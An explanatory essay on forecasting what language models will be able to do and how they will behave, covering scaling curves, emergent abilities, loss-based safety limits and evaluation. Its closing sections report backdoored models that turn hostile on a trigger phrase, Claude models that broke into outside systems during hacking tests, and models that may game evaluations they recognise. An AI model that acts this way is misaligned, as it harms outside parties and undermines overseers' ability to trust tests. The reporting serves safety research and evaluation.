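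*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the choice of measure matters because common methods can make large networks look more alike than they are. CKA, another popular score, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs. When networks have many units and the test has few examples, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks, so wide networks look alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks get better matches by chance.

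To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They set the zero point at a level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbors stayed near 0.85. So better language models seem to match vision models more in which inputs they represent as similar, but not in how similar they represent them to be.

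Later work narrows the claim further. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the agreement weakens, and its trend with ability fades, as the test requires degrees of similarity to match more closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding that the overlap drops sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbors stays fixed, but holds steady if that number grows in proportion to the test set. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, but ten out of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%, so the models seem to agree more about broad groups than about fine distinctions.

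None of these studies tested whether a small model predicts a large one's performance better when their representations are similar. A builder has more reason to trust direct records of how well small experiments have predicted large-scale results, such as the one in DataDecide.

### Running a fair comparison

Every candidate needs the same amount of tuning, over a range wide enough to include its own best settings. If the best learning rate is the highest one tested, the search should include higher rates. Nobody can repeat this search on the largest models, so the rule for adjusting the settings as models grow must also suit each candidate. When comparing datasets, using a tiny learning rate is a promising shortcut if tuning for each one would take too much compute.

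The number of sizes to test depends on what the builder is comparing. For datasets, the DataDecide results support putting most of the compute into one size, as large as the builder can run, and using a second mainly as a check. Comparing optimizers or architectures requires several sizes, and the speedup at each size is more informative than which design wins. In the opening example, design B loses at both 1 and 10 units of compute, but its speedup rises from 0.16 to 0.51. If the speedup keeps growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it will pass 1 at about 38 units. Testing a third size would show whether the trend is holding.

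Repeating some runs with different seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. If two candidates differ by less than that, the builder should treat them as tied and choose the one that needs less compute or is simpler.

Anyone who publishes a ranking should report the largest model size tested, the amount of data per parameter and the measure of performance. The dataset and optimizer experiments described here used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's speedup of 1.4 is therefore a result for models in that range, and a builder who relied on it for a 25-billion-parameter model like Marin's would be extrapolating by a factor of about 18.

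## Forecasting what a trained model will be able to do

A builder who can accurately forecast a model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in the text, but users care about whole tasks, such as writing a program that runs. A tiny change in the loss can accompany a large change in how often the model completes a task correctly.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of success is p²⁰. If p rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of success rises from 12% to 82%, while the loss on each step, −ln p, falls from 0.105 to 0.010. If one token in a hundred is a step of this kind and nothing else changes, the model's average loss falls by only about 0.001. That difference is too small to predict even with a forecast as accurate as Marin's for Delphi,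 which had a margin of about 0.004.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

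Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. The 20-step task shows how this can happen. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error rate per step to a third:

| Compute | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.08% |
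| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 80% |

The error rate falls steadily, but the success rate seems to rise suddenly from zero. Given 100 of these tasks, the smallest model has a 92% chance of failing them all.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, and the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. When they used more test questions, they found that the small models already scored better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

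This suggests forecasting something that changes smoothly and then converting it into a success rate. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-4. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it accurately forecast the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems. (In the example above, the logarithm of the success rate is 20 × ln p.) But the company also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend in which larger models did worse on hindsight neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out.

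The dispute left open how to find the quantity that changes smoothly in a real task, which doesn't come divided into 20 equal steps. Models can also recover from mistakes. A model that learns to catch and repair half of its errors raises its effective p from 0.90 to 0.95 and its success rate from 12% to 36%, even though it makes errors just as often.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, but on certain tasks they stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scores. If all of a builder's small models are above that threshold, their scores on those tasks show no trend from which to predict a larger model's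 performance.

### From compute to loss to score

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They first extrapolate the loss from smaller models, preferably the loss on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on general text. They then convert that loss into a score using a curve fitted to models whose scores are known.

Suppose the benchmark has four choices per question, and the second curve is

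$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.70}{1+e^{10(L-0.9)}}$$

where L is the loss on the correct answers. A model with a loss of 1.2 scores 28%, barely above guessing. A model with a loss of 0.9 scores 60%, and one with 0.8 scores 76%. If the first step forecasts 0.90 and the true loss turns out to be 0.85, the score forecast is too low by almost 9 points. The same error at a loss of 1.4 would make almost no difference. The conversion thus magnifies errors most in the range where the model is improving fastest, which is usually the range the builder is asking about.

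*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3. Meta first measured the trend in loss on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using small models trained with at most 10²² operations. For the second step, it added its older and larger Llama 2 models. The forecast for the largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was only slightly too low. The method extrapolated impressively far, but the second step depended on large models that Meta had already built, which a developer working on its first large model would not have.

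In a later test with fully open models, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from a ladder of smaller models that took about 1% as much compute to train (*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, 2024). Their forecasts were within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks, but had larger errors on tasks whose scores fluctuated more during training. The two-step method may not be the best one, since errors from each step can compound. In experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitting accuracy directly to training compute extrapolated better.

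Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on how the model divides the rest of the probability among the wrong answers. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, it gets the question wrong when one of the alternatives has 40%, but right when three alternatives have about 23% each. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

### How often the curves hold

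Successful forecasts on a few chosen benchmarks don't show how well the method works on a benchmark chosen at random. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested its models. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit closely on only 18 of them (39%). As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, fluctuated wildly, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

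The text used to measure the loss can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models did better when compared at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code. This is probably because RedPajama contains code, which lowers its models' loss on code without making them any better at conversation.

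Even on the same benchmark, scores can follow different trends in two laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two projects had in common and found different trends in three. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other. The projects had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

The 39% figure may be too low, because some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular if the data included larger models. One of the three conflicting tasks showed no trend in one project only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. This is little help to a builder who has only small models to forecast from. The team that trained the models behind the 46 tasks had forecast only an average over tasks, which tends to be smoother because irregularities partly cancel. Lourie and colleagues limit their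 conclusion to current practice and point out that training neural networks was once unreliable too.

The review *Small-Scale Experiments* contrasts this finding with a more encouraging one from 2025, when Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same level of ability, even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters or tokenizer. According to the review, better scoring removes only some of the irregularity. A builder who keeps the data fixed can therefore be fairly confident in a forecast of a broad average. There is much less reason to trust a forecast of a single dangerous ability, and anyone worried about one should at least check that its curve has held for existing models.

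### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts stop at the end of pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, an automatic checker grades the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. Progress is usually reported as a pass rate, which measures ability directly, so a forecaster doesn't need a second curve to convert it.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

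$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The team preferred this curve to a power law because its fits were more stable. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the curve does not yet fit well.

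The project used over 400,000 GPU-hours. In its longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the formula separates two things people often confuse, how high a recipe can take a model and how quickly it gets there. A recipe that learns quickly but has a low ceiling will lead at first and fall behind later, like design A in the comparison of loss curves. A larger model also helped. One that uses 17 billion parameters at a time needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake a model with 8 billion.

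The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of a run. Take a model that starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours. Its first three measurements in the table below fall exactly on a straight line that gains 5 points per doubling:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 45% |
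| 20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 54% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 57% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 78% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both kinds of formula and found that each fitted the measured range almost perfectly. Forecasts up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. The two formulas in the table are only one point apart after a doubling, so an accurate forecast at that range is weak evidence of which is right. The best pretraining forecasts have covered increases in compute of 300 times or more. The held-out problems were also of the same kind as the training problems, so a good forecast of the pass rate doesn't show how much the model will improve at other tasks.

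### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, this gap between loss and ability became a matter of safety policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

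Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, OpenAI argues that perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 give the figures:

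| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

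The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to indicate a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

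These figures are strong evidence against using loss alone. They are weaker evidence against the proposal as Kaplan describes it, which includes other measurements. Among the Claude models of 2026, those with lower loss mostly score higher. The exception in the table is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly worse. So loss may still be a useful guide within one company while its later training changes slowly.

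Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make a capability score look worse, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie.

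The third objection is that developers whose pretraining was restricted would do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Kaplan's evidence is an automated test of four Claude models that went through later training together. Higher scores mean worse behavior, and the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, while the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

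The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supported publishing the numbers but noted that different tokenizers and datasets make them hard to compare. In OpenAI's own data, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The post also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This slightly overstates the case, because there were forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3. But those covered only particular benchmarks chosen in advance, and no formula predicts from a model's loss which abilities it will have.

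### Models ahead of the trend

Outsiders seldom know how much compute a developer used or what loss its model reached, so they mostly extrapolate from past scores over time, and those trends can change. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

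OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code, contain a sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over the next nine months, the old trend implied a fall of 0.017 and the new one a fall of 0.117. 机器之心 reports that METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores.

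In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user objected that public information largely explains the jump. In this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, someone who knew the company's plans could have foreseen the break, but the trend line alone would not have been enough.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, also exceeded expectations. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. It considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. Skeptics had also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range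 of cybersecurity benchmarks.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on self-contained challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. As in the 20-step task, a modest gain in reliability per step would produce this pattern, but other explanations, such as better planning, would also fit.

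The steepest rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Forecasters can extrapolate almost nothing from scores near zero, so even someone who expected fast progress had little basis for predicting a particular score.

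GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30 extra points came from the way the testers ran the same model. A forecast of what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's tools, instructions and computing time. Users keep finding better ways to run a model after its release, so its abilities can keep improving after training ends.

### Behavior nobody asked for

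A model's behavior is harder to forecast than its abilities because builders often don't know what to measure. In a well-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to coding, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The team was studying something else when it found the effect.

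In further experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a security class, so the code alone was not responsible. In another version, the model learned to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger phrase. It then gave hostile answers to other questions only when they contained the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

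A plausible explanation is that the training examples fit more than one general rule, such as "write insecure code" and "harm the user". Both rules give the same answers on the training data and on new examples of the same kind, so neither the training loss nor the test loss shows which one the model learned. The rules give different answers only on other kinds of questions, which the classical bounds on test error don't cover because they apply only to data from the same source as the training data.

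Builders can now test for this effect on small models before a large run, but only because somebody first found it in a finished model. They have no general method for listing the rules that a dataset permits or for predicting which one a network will learn.

### Testing the finished model

Developers still learn most of what they know about a model's behavior by running it and reading the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how laborious this can be. During tests of their hacking skills, Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth case turned up in August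 among those the company was collecting for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. If such events occurred independently and at a constant rate, a tester would have an 81% chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs. In general, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 trials that limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. These calculations also overstate what testing can show. All four incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built, so the risk depended heavily on the circumstances, and after release the model will meet circumstances that no tester tried.

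A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether good results reflect the model's real tendencies or it learned during training to game the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several limitations of its own assessment, including that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

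METR reviewed that report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The reviewers thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

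The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, although METR says the company made no redactions. The review's reasoning also limits how long its conclusion will hold. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the judgment has to be made again for each more capable model, and developers can't reliably predict which one will be capable enough to overturn it.
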